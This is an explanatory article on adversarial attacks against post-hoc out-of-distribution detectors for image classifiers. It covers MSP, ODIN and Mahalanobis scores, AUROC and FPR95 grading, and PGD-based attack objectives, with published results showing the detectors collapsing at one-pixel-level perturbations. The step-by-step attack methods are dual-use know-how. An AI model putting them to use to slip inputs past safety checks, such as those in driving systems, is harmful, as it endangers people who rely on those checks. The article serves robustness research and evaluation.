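# Small perturbations that defeat post-hoc out-of-distribution detectors

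## What does a post-hoc out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it graded?

A post-hoc out-of-distribution detector is a check that an engineer adds to an image classifier after training. It computes one number from the classifier's response to a picture and compares that number with a threshold. Depending on the result, the system either accepts the picture and uses the predicted class, or rejects it as unlike the training data and may pass it to a person. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, also called outliers, are of a different kind from the data the classifier learned from, while in-distribution inputs are of the same kind. Researchers have published dozens of these detectors since 2016, and many do well on ordinary photographs, but several of the best known fail badly when somebody changes the photographs by a single brightness level per pixel.

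### Why a classifier needs a way to refuse

A classifier can only choose among the classes of its training set. CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it will assign one of those ten classes even to a photograph of an apple. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the problem to early deep learning's closed-world assumption that a deployed model would meet only inputs like those in its training set. They give the example of a self-driving system that should instead alert the driver and hand over control when it meets an unfamiliar scene.

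A classifier's ordinary output doesn't mark the apple as a bad case. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observed that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. When they fed random noise into a network that recognises handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. A medical model with the same fault would make confident errors without flagging them for a doctor to review.

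### From pixels to a verdict

A neural network turns a picture into an answer in stages. Each layer computes new quantities from those of the layer before, and the last stage before the answer is typically a list of several hundred numbers or more, the features, which amount to a compressed description of the picture. A final layer takes weighted sums of the features, one sum per class. These sums are the logits: raw class scores, positive or negative, on no fixed scale. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. With n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

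pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a ten-class network spreads all of its probability over those ten classes whatever the picture shows. It has no eleventh entry for "none of these".

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability or MSP, as its score:

MSP(x) = max over i of pᵢ(x)

The detector accepts an image x if MSP(x) is above a threshold γ and rejects it otherwise. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, explains that a well-trained network puts a probability close to 1 on one class for a familiar image, while no class is likely to receive so much for an outlier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection"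 and describes MSP as a baseline that later methods do not easily beat.

In a made-up example with three classes, an image with logits of 5, 2 and 1 gets probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so its MSP is 0.94. A second image with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 has an MSP of about 0.51. With γ at 0.7, the detector accepts the first image and rejects the second. If the second image's largest logit rises from 2 to 3 and the others stay the same, its MSP rises to 0.74 and the detector accepts it. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves noted that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, because softmax contains an exponential.

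An engineer can set γ without any outliers by scoring held-out familiar images and picking the value that, say, 95% of them exceed. With any γ, the detector can make two kinds of error, which *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a car that reads traffic signs. If the detector accepts a mailbox, the classifier has to give it a label, perhaps "stop sign", and the car acts on that label. If the detector rejects a real stop sign, the car does not stop.

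*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares about forty detection methods under the same conditions, defines post-hoc methods as those that take effect only when the classifier is in use, after ordinary training. Their advantage is that they leave the classifier unchanged, so every post-hoc method in the benchmark has the same classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, 95.06%. Methods that retrain the network can raise or lower that accuracy. RotPred ended at 95.35% and CSI at 91.16%.

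Most post-hoc detectors use either the classifier's outputs (its logits or probabilities) or its features. MSP, ODIN and the energy score use the outputs. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before taking the largest probability, while the energy score combines all the logits. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, usually measure how far a new image lies from the training images. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) sorts 16 post-hoc detectors by what they use, and a few, such as ViM, combine features with logits. A familiar image tends to have a high MSP but a low energy score.

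### Two grades: AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which different users will set differently. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of in-distribution images the detector accepts against the share of outliers it accepts, across all possible thresholds. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector scores a random in-distribution image as more familiar than a random outlier. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

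Suppose three in-distribution images have MSP scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three outliers have scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. There are nine ways to pair an in-distribution image with an outlier. The images at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all three outliers, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The image at 0.70 scores higher than the outliers at 0.60 and 0.40 but lower than the one at 0.80, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

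The second common grade, FPR95, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, uses this definition, and so do Chen and colleagues. Three images are too few for an exact 95%, but if the detector has to accept all three familiar ones, γ must be just below 0.70. The detector then accepts the outlier at 0.80 and rejects the other two, so the rate is one in three.

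Readers who compare papers need to check which group counts as "positive" in "false positive rate". Zhang and colleagues count the outliers as positive, so their rate is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. This can differ a good deal from the rate calculated with familiar images as positive. *RankOOD* (2025) reports MSP's rate for the harder outliers as 48.17% with CIFAR-10 as the training set and 54.80% with CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. Its AUROC figures for MSP match those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal, so it presumably follows their convention too. AUROC is the same under either convention, since swapping the two groups and reversing the score leaves every pair in the same order.

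AUROC measures only how the scores are ordered, not how far apart they are. If the three outliers in the example scored 0.69, 0.68 and 0.67, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but only 0.01 would separate the lowest-scoring familiar image from the highest-scoring outlier, too little to place a threshold with confidence. For this reason, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that the usual metrics take too little account of the threshold, and they propose one that penalises poor separation. But measuring only order is useful when the raw probabilities are misleading. The noise images averaged 91% confidence, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 on them because the real digits usually scored even higher.

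### Near and far outliers

An AUROC also depends on which outliers the tester picks. Testers usually take one whole dataset as in-distribution and draw the outliers from other datasets with different classes. Researchers write such a test as "CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10", with the in-distribution set first.

That test is the standard case of near outliers. CIFAR-100 covers animals, flowers, household devices, vehicles and much else. Its images differ from CIFAR-10's only in what they depict, since both sets contain small photographs of the same size and look, taken from one larger collection of tiny images. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is a case of far outliers. SVHN consists of house numbers from street photographs, so its images differ from CIFAR-10's in both content and visible style. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, distinguishes near outliers, which differ only in meaning, from far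 outliers, which also differ obviously in appearance. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still groups the test sets this way.

Far outliers are usually easier to detect. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reported in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that several methods already had an AUROC close to 0.99 on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, when the best result on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 was about 0.85. They raised the second figure to 0.96 by scoring the features of a large network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much bigger collection of labelled photographs. MSP on the same network reached 0.92. They also tried the near task, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, by eye and scored about 0.96, but their version was easier than the network's because they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

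The results that Zhang and colleagues give for MSP show how much the grade of one unchanged method moves with the test:

| In-distribution set | Near outliers | Far outliers | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
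| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 0.760 | 0.852 |

On CIFAR-100, contrary to the general pattern, MSP detects far outliers less well than near ones. The basis for the near and far labels also differs between rows. Zhang and colleagues sorted outliers by content for the CIFAR sets, but by how hard they were to detect in practice for ImageNet-1K, because its thousand classes are so diverse.

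### How small is a small perturbation?

Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, because blur changes the photograph's appearance but not what it shows. The perturbations used to attack detectors change an image far less than blur does, but an attacker chooses them deliberately.

Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so that one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004. If δ is the list of changes to an image's values, the perturbation budget ε, in what mathematicians call the L-infinity norm, is a cap on the largest of them:

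‖δ‖∞ = max over j of |δⱼ| ≤ ε

The altered image must also remain valid, with every value still between 0 and 1. Under a budget of 1/255, a value of 128 on the 0–255 scale may become 127 or 129. Under 8/255 it may become anything from 120 to 136, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. Chen and colleagues use 1/255 as their default, and Lorenz and colleagues give 8/255 as a typical limit for keeping an image's meaning intact. People often cannot see such changes, although 8/255 can show as faint grain on a smooth background. Researchers use this limit on the size of the change as a stand-in for invisibility, without measuring what viewers notice.

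The budget doesn't limit how many values can change, so all of them can change at once, each in its own direction. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and with a budget of 1/255 each value can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same. That allows up to 3 to the power 3,072 versions of the image, a number with more than 1,400 digits, and an attacker needs only one that the detector misclassifies.

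In the worked example with six images, an attacker could perturb the three outliers within the budget so that their scores rise to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92. The familiar images keep their scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. Only one of the nine pairs is then in the right order (0.95 against 0.92), so the AUROC drops from 0.89 to 0.11. At the old threshold just below 0.70, the detector accepts every outlier.

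An AUROC of 0.5 means the score separates outliers from in-distribution images no better than chance. At 0.11, the outliers tend to score as more familiar than the in-distribution images. Relying on the score is then worse than flipping a coin, which would reject about half of the outliers. Reversing the score would in theory restore the AUROC to 0.89, but the user would have to know that the outliers had been attacked. On untouched images, the reversed score would have an AUROC of 0.11.

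Real detectors do perform this badly. When Chen and colleagues perturbed both the outliers and the familiar images by at most 1/255, the average AUROC of MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 0.92 to 0.10 across six outlier sets.

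## How is a perturbation chosen that flips the detector's verdict?

An image has too many possible versions to find a perturbation by trial and error, so Chen and colleagues computed which way to nudge each colour value to move the detector's score the wrong way, made a small change, and computed again. Nearly all attacks on detectors work like this, and they differ mainly in what they use to compute the direction of the change.

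### Outlier attacks and inlier attacks

In an outlier attack, the attacker perturbs an outlier so that the detector accepts it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a perturbed mailbox that a car treats as a stop sign. In an inlier attack, the attacker perturbs an in-distribution image so that the detector rejects it. Their example is a perturbed stop sign that the car ignores.

An outlier attack makes the system behave as if it had no detector. An inlier attack can be worse than having no detector, because the classifier alone might have read the stop sign correctly. If rejected images go to a person, the attack may cause only delay and extra work, but a moving car has little time to wait. Chen and colleagues say that earlier work on this problem dealt mainly with perturbed outliers and that they were the first to consider perturbed in-distribution images.

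Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, call the inlier attack PGD-min and the outlier attack PGD-max. The names fit a score that is high for familiar images, such as MSP. If the score is low for familiar images, as the energy score is, the attacker instead raises it for inliers and lowers it for outliers.

A test can perturb the familiar images, the outliers, or both. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, point out that perturbing both effectively doubles the perturbation budget. To put a familiar image and an outlier in the wrong order, an attacker who can perturb only one of them has to push its score across the whole gap between them, while an attacker who can perturb both can push the two scores towards each other.

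### Following the gradient

The gradient of the detector's score lists how fast the score changes as each colour value in the image increases. Deep-learning software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

Suppose the score's slope is either 0.1 or −0.1 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. The attacker raises the values with positive slopes by one brightness level and lowers the rest by one level. The score then goes up by about 3,072 × 0.1 / 255, or 1.2. If the attacker didn't know the signs and chose up or down at random for each value, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.02, less than a fiftieth as much.

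The attacker uses only the sign of each slope because the budget caps each value separately. A value with a small slope may move as far as one with a large slope, so the attacker does best by moving every value as far as the budget allows. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this in a single step.

That plan is the best one only while the slopes stay the same, and in a neural network they change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps:

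1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the gradient at the perturbed image.
3. Move every value up or down by a fixed step, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Cut back any value that has moved further than the budget allows or left the range from 0 to 1, then return to step 2.

The fourth step is the projection, which keeps each value within the budget. With a budget of one level, a value that began at 128 and has already risen to 129 cannot go to 130, so the projection returns it to 129. If its gradient later turns negative, the value can go down to 128 and then 127, so the attack can revise earlier choices.

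### The attack on softmax scores

Chen and colleagues wrote one algorithm for detectors that use softmax probabilities and another for the Mahalanobis detector. The first follows the loop above and chooses its objective according to the kind of image. Let Fᵢ(x′) be the softmax probability of class i for the perturbed image x′, and K the number of classes. The algorithm makes one of these two quantities as small as it can:

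for an outlier: −Σᵢ Fᵢ(x′) log Fᵢ(x′)

for an in-distribution image: −(1/K) Σᵢ log Fᵢ(x′)

The first is the entropy of the output, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Lowering it concentrates the probability, so an outlier gets a confident prediction. The second is the cross-entropy between the output and the uniform distribution, which is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. Lowering it flattens the output, which makes the prediction for an in-distribution image look uncertain.

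If δ is the current perturbation, ℓ the chosen objective and ξ the step size, each round replaces δ by

Π(δ − ξ · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)))

where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the projection.

In the earlier three-class example, raising the outlier's top logit from 2 to 3 made the detector accept it. The same change lowers the entropy of the softmax output from 1.02, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10, to 0.75. For the familiar image with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the softmax output is 2.40. If the attack cuts the top logit to 2.5, this cross-entropy falls to 1.27 and the MSP falls from 0.94 to 0.55, so the detector rejects the image.

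Chen and colleagues used a step size of 1/255, ten steps and a random start. Their default budget of 1/255 lets each pixel value move at most one level up or down from its original, so two steps can cross the whole range and ten leave room for several changes of direction.

They used this algorithm against MSP, against ODIN and against networks trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a classifier to give flat outputs on a collection of sample outliers. It does not exactly match any of them. Entropy and MSP usually, but not always, move in opposite directions. A ten-class output with probability 0.5 on one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 1.79. An output of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, with almost nothing on the other classes, has both a lower entropy, 0.95, and a lower MSP.

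The mismatch is larger for ODIN, because the attack uses the plain softmax output and ignores ODIN's changes to the logits and the image. ODIN changes the image with a gradient-sign step that raises the confidence. This step was about a third of a brightness level in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. An attack on ODIN's actual score might be more effective.

### The attack on Mahalanobis scores

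The Mahalanobis detector reads features from several layers of the network. At each layer ℓ it computes a closeness score M_ℓ, which is minus the squared distance from the image's features to the nearest class average, measured relative to how widely the training features spread in each direction. A logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, then combines the layers:

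p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x))), with s(x) = Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x) + b

Here α_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ and b is a constant. Chen and colleagues fitted these numbers on 1,000 training images and 1,000 outliers. A p near 1 means the image looks familiar.

Their second algorithm attacks p. This time it makes the objective as large as possible, so the step has a plus sign:

for an in-distribution image: −log p(x′)

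for an outlier: −log(1 − p(x′))

The logistic regression would receive these penalties in training for a wrong answer. If a familiar image has s = 2, then p is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the attack pushes s down to −2, p falls to 0.12 and the penalty rises to 2.13. The budget, step size and number of steps are the same as before.

The attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. The logistic function and the logarithm in the objective change the gradient's size, but they leave these signs unchanged for outliers and reverse all of them for familiar images. Each step is therefore the one the attacker would take to increase s directly for an outlier or decrease it for a familiar image.

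The attack again skips part of the detector, the preprocessing that moves each image slightly towards the nearest class before measuring the distances.

### Any score with a gradient will do

Fort drops the separate objectives and follows the gradient of the score itself:

x ← x + η · sign(∇score(x)) to raise the score, with a minus sign to lower it

The same rule works for any score that software can differentiate. Fort applied it to MSP, to two versions of the Mahalanobis distance and to a detector built on CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. To attack a group of detectors whose scores are averaged, he followed the gradient of the average.

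Fort's attack takes 30 steps of 0.0003 each, less than a tenth of a brightness level, with no random start or projection. For each image, he recorded the score and the largest pixel change along the way, then interpolated to find the score at a change of 1/255. Any pixel value that keeps moving in one direction changes by that much after about 13 steps, so the later steps have little effect on the result. PGD can keep improving a perturbation after it reaches the limit, so Fort's figures probably understate what an attacker could do within the same limit.

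*RODEO* (2025), which proposes a way to train outlier detectors, covers both directions with one rule. Its score O is high for outliers, and the attack repeats

x ← x + α · sign(∇(y · O(x)))

with y = 1 for an in-distribution image and y = −1 for an outlier. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) defends this kind of attack as a fair basis for comparing detectors, since all of them define a score.

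Some scores are difficult to differentiate. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines an energy score, a measure of how stable the prediction is when the image is flipped or cropped, and an estimate of how close the prediction is to changing. That estimate contains a gradient, so an exact attack would need the gradient of a gradient. When Gursoy and Mansard attack their own detector, they recompute the estimate at every step but treat it as a constant when they calculate the step's direction. An attack like this, designed with knowledge of the whole detection method, is called an adaptive attack.

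### Detector attacks and classifier attacks

All the attacks so far are detector attacks, which optimize the perturbation against the detector's score. A classifier attack uses the same steps and budget but aims only to change the predicted class. It maximizes the classifier's loss, usually −log F_y(x′), where y is the correct class. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call an attack on the detector itself an "end-to-end attack", and Karunanayake and colleagues likewise distinguish the gradient of the OOD score from the gradient of the classification loss.

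An attack that fools the classifier may not fool the detector, and vice versa. A classifier attack might turn a confident "stop sign" into a confident "speed limit". The car then misreads the sign, but the detector still accepts the image because MSP has hardly changed. An inlier attack can lower the top probability until the detector rejects the image, without changing the predicted class. An outlier attack on MSP usually produces whichever class is easiest to make confident, so an attacker who needs the mailbox to pass as a stop sign has to steer the class as well. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector each did much more damage to their own target than to the other.

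The usual attack on a classifier needs the image's correct label, but an outlier belongs to none of the classifier's classes. The only label that either of Chen and colleagues' objectives uses is whether the image is an outlier.

Researchers disagree about how a detector should treat an image altered by an attack on the classifier. Chen and colleagues count a slightly perturbed image of a stop sign as in-distribution because it still shows a stop sign, so a detector that accepts it is right even if the classifier mislabels it. Gursoy and Mansard count such images as outliers in their main experiments and give a detector credit for rejecting them. An AUROC "under attack" can therefore measure how well a detector accepts these images in one paper and how well it rejects them in another.

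An attacker can also try to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Gursoy and Mansard add the gradient that raises the classification loss to a gradient that makes the image look more familiar. They first scale both gradients to the same length, so that a weight λ controls the balance between them. Setting λ = 0 attacks only the classifier. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and the best λ for each network, 86% to 99% of the images were both misclassified and accepted by the detector.

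### What the attacker has to know

To compute these gradients, an attacker needs white-box access, including the network's weights and the formula for the score. Against the Mahalanobis detector, the attacker also needs the class averages, the measured spread of the features and the layer weights. The attacker doesn't need the threshold γ, which neither of Chen and colleagues' algorithms uses, because the attack pushes the score as far as the budget allows.

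White-box access is a strong assumption for a private system. It is more plausible for a detector built on a publicly available network, which is a common use of post-hoc methods. Testers also choose it because a detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should withstand one with less.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can't look inside the network. Lorenz and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker sends queries and observes the responses. *ATOM* (2020), a training method from Chen's group, includes a simple attack of this type. It makes 75 corrupted copies of each outlier and keeps the one that the detector rates as most familiar. These are ordinary image corruptions, so the tiny pixel budget doesn't apply. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used FGSM for this because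 single-step perturbations tend to transfer better than multi-step ones.

### Why an attack can only overstate robustness

Chen and colleagues define a detector's worst-case error as the average of two rates, the share of familiar images that some allowed perturbation would make the detector reject and the share of outliers that some allowed perturbation would make it accept. Calculating either rate exactly would mean checking every allowed perturbation of every image. An attack checks only a few per image. If one of them flips the verdict, the image certainly counts as an error, but if none does, another perturbation might still have worked.

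An attack may not find the worst perturbation, so the error measured under attack is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the measured robustness is an upper bound on the true robustness. The measured AUROC is likewise an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, which occurs when every familiar image gets the least familiar score an allowed perturbation can give it and every outlier gets the most familiar.

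This makes a weak attack good enough to show that a detector fails, but not to show that it holds up. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran 10 steps against other people's detectors and 100 against their own. *RODEO* reports tests with 1,000 steps and ten random restarts, where the attacker begins again from a new random perturbation each time. Published tests vary a good deal:

| Study | Images perturbed | Steps | Budget |
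|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Both groups | 10 | 1/255 by default, up to 4/255 |
| Fort | Outliers, for the AUROC figures | 30 | No cap; score read off at 1/255 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Each group alone, then both | 10, or 100 for their own detector | 8/255 |
| Stoica and colleagues | Each group alone | 40 | 2/255 to 8/255 |
| Gursoy and Mansard | In-distribution images | 40 | 4/255 |

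More attack steps do not always help. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, attacked their own networks with 500 steps and five restarts, using the classifier's confidence as the objective. On networks trained on handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, the attack very often got stuck because the random start had moved the image into a region where the network's output was flat and every gradient was zero. A high score after such an attack is therefore weak evidence that no successful perturbation exists. Ruling one out requires a proof that covers every allowed perturbation, and Bitterwolf and colleagues designed their training method to make such proofs computable.

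## How far does detection fall under attack?

In 2020, Chen and colleagues measured how far detection fell under perturbations of up to one brightness level. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues did the same for a newer kind of network, with perturbations of up to eight levels. Both used classifiers trained in the ordinary way and attacks of only ten steps.

### One brightness level

Chen and colleagues trained separate DenseNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. They compared 10,000 test images from each dataset with six outlier sets. For the two CIFAR networks, these were SVHN, Textures, Places365, the scene collection iSUN, and cropped and shrunk versions of LSUN, another scene collection. For the GTSRB network, CIFAR-10 replaced SVHN. The attack perturbed every test and outlier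 image by at most 1/255.

The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack, averaged over the six outlier sets. The last two rows come from networks trained with outlier exposure.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.916 → 0.103 | 0.719 → 0.024 | 0.985 → 0.733 |
| ODIN | 0.939 → 0.285 | 0.836 → 0.210 | 0.988 → 0.754 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.885 → 0.325 | 0.709 → 0.179 | 0.983 → 0.705 |
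| MSP, outlier exposure | 0.985 → 0.251 | 0.877 → 0.029 | 0.999 → 0.961 |
| ODIN, outlier exposure | 0.986 → 0.343 | 0.901 → 0.200 | 0.999 → 0.972 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack made MSP rank most pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the wrong order and raised its FPR95 from 52% to 99.98%. Chen and colleagues also calculated the lowest average of the two error rates that any threshold could achieve. For MSP, this average rose from 14% on unperturbed images to 50% under attack, the same as for a detector that accepts every image.

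The noise makes the detectors collapse only when the attacker aims it at the detection score. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images by the same 1/255 but aimed the attack at the predicted class. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, and so reject 5%, MSP rejected 10.8% of the attacked images, Mahalanobis 7.1% and ODIN 4.0%.

Detection held up better on the road-sign network, and so did classification. Under a classifier attack of 1/255, that network still classified 88% of images correctly, compared with 25% for the CIFAR-10 network and 7% for the CIFAR-100 network. MSP's AUROC under the detector attack was also highest for the road-sign network and lowest for the CIFAR-100 network. Chen and colleagues did not investigate why the road-sign network was more robust.

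A detector can have an AUROC above 0.7 and still be useless. For Mahalanobis on road signs, FPR95 under attack was 100%. The attack had lowered the scores of at least one road sign in twenty below those of practically every outlier, so a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the signs also accepted all the outliers.

Doubling the perturbation budget removed most of the advantage that road signs had over CIFAR-10. On road signs, all three detectors on the ordinary network had AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.28 at 2/255 and below 0.08 at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC was already down to 0.012 at 2/255.

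### Training on outliers that nobody has perturbed

Outlier exposure is a natural remedy to try because it trains the network directly to be unsure about outliers. Chen and colleagues used a very large collection of small web images as the outliers, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. On unperturbed images, this cut FPR95 for MSP on CIFAR-10 from 52% to 4.5%.

Under attack it rose to 99.99%. The AUROC of 0.251 was better than the ordinary network's 0.103, but the outliers still usually ranked as more familiar than the CIFAR images. On CIFAR-100 the gain under attack was half a percentage point. The network is trained to give flat outputs only on the sample outliers themselves, while the attack searches their neighbours one brightness level away.

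Road signs are a partial exception. With outlier exposure, MSP's AUROC was 0.961 under the 1/255 attack and still 0.669 at 4/255. But FPR95 rose from 26% at 1/255 to 97% at 2/255, so by 2/255 the detector no longer worked at a practical threshold.

### How far to trust the remaining AUROC

The table's ranking of ODIN and Mahalanobis as more robust than MSP on the CIFAR networks is doubtful. The attacks left out parts of the ODIN and Mahalanobis calculations, so the remaining AUROC may overstate their robustness. Their lead nearly disappears with a larger budget. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, MSP had an AUROC of 0.001, and ODIN and Mahalanobis had 0.011 each.

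Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, with fixed random seeds, so the table has no error bars. Different seeds might well shift individual entries, but a drop from 0.92 to 0.10 is far too large to come from the choice of seed.

### Transformers and a larger budget

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into patches and combine information across them. Fort had attacked transformers earlier in 2022, with perturbations of size 1/255. ViT-based detectors were then among the best on untouched images. For example, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.995 with a ViT trained on CIFAR-10.

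The test used eight outlier sets: MNIST, Tiny ImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, and collections of photographs of birds, flowers and household objects. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and took ten steps from one random start. Besides MSP and Mahalanobis, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested two other scores. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts an image's distance to the training set as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. OpenMax adjusts the logits with a statistical model fitted to each class.

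They perturbed the familiar images alone, then the outliers alone, then both groups:

| Training set and score | Untouched | Familiar images perturbed | Outliers perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, relative Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10, OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
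| CIFAR-100, MSP | 0.879 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.053 | 0.279 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100, relative Mahalanobis | 0.915 | 0.365 | 0.361 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-100, OpenMax | 0.907 | 0.086 | 0.166 | 0.001 |

Every figure under attack is below 0.5. MSP does worse when the attacker perturbs the outliers, and Mahalanobis does worse when the attacker perturbs the familiar images. A test that perturbs only one group can therefore make either detector look better, depending on the group.

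The AUROC also varied among the outlier sets included in these averages. For relative Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10, the AUROC with perturbed outliers was 0.235 on the bird photographs and 0.621 on the household objects. Birds are hard to detect even without an attack (0.760), because CIFAR-10 has a bird class. When the attack perturbed both the CIFAR-10 images and the outliers, the AUROC was at most 0.039 on every outlier set.

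In an appendix, Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test with a perturbation size of 4/255. MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.578 when only the familiar images were perturbed, 0.280 when only the outliers were, and 0.013 when both were. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures were 0.362, 0.157 and 0.005.

The ten-step attack does not always find the worst perturbation. For OpenMax on CIFAR-10 with perturbed familiar images, the AUROC was 0.339 at 4/255 but 0.346 at 8/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the true worst-case AUROC at 8/255 is at most 0.339, lower than the published figure.

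A longer attack on the same kind of network lowered detection at least as much. On a ViT trained on Tiny ImageNet, a 100-step attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced MSP from 0.924 to 0.229 when the familiar images were perturbed, 0.040 when the outliers were perturbed and 0.000 when both were. The training set also changed, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference from the CIFAR results.

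### Why two-sided figures approach zero

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.495 when the attacker perturbed only the outliers and 0.000 when the attacker perturbed the in-distribution images as well.

Suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve. The AUROC is then Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the two group averages, divided by the square root of the sum of the two variances. Suppose also that an attack shifts all the scores in a group by the same amount. Perturbing the familiar images reduces d by some amount a, and perturbing the outliers reduces it by some amount b. The four AUROCs are then:

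untouched: Φ(d)

familiar images perturbed: Φ(d − a)

outliers perturbed: Φ(d − b)

both perturbed: Φ(d − a − b)

If a one-sided attack lowers the AUROC to 0.5, it has moved one group exactly on top of the other, so a or b equals d. If each attack can do this alone, the two together lower the AUROC to Φ(−d), which is 1 minus the AUROC without an attack. An AUROC of 0.95 would fall to 0.05, and one of 0.995 would fall to 0.005.

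The measured results fit this formula well. For relative Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of 0.951 without an attack gives d = 1.65, and the AUROCs of 0.427 and 0.446 under one-sided attacks give a = 1.84 and b = 1.79. The formula then predicts an AUROC of Φ(−1.98), or 0.024, under the two-sided attack, and the measured value was 0.025. For MSP, it predicts 0.001, compared with a measured 0.002. Real scores need not follow bell curves, so agreement this close is partly luck.

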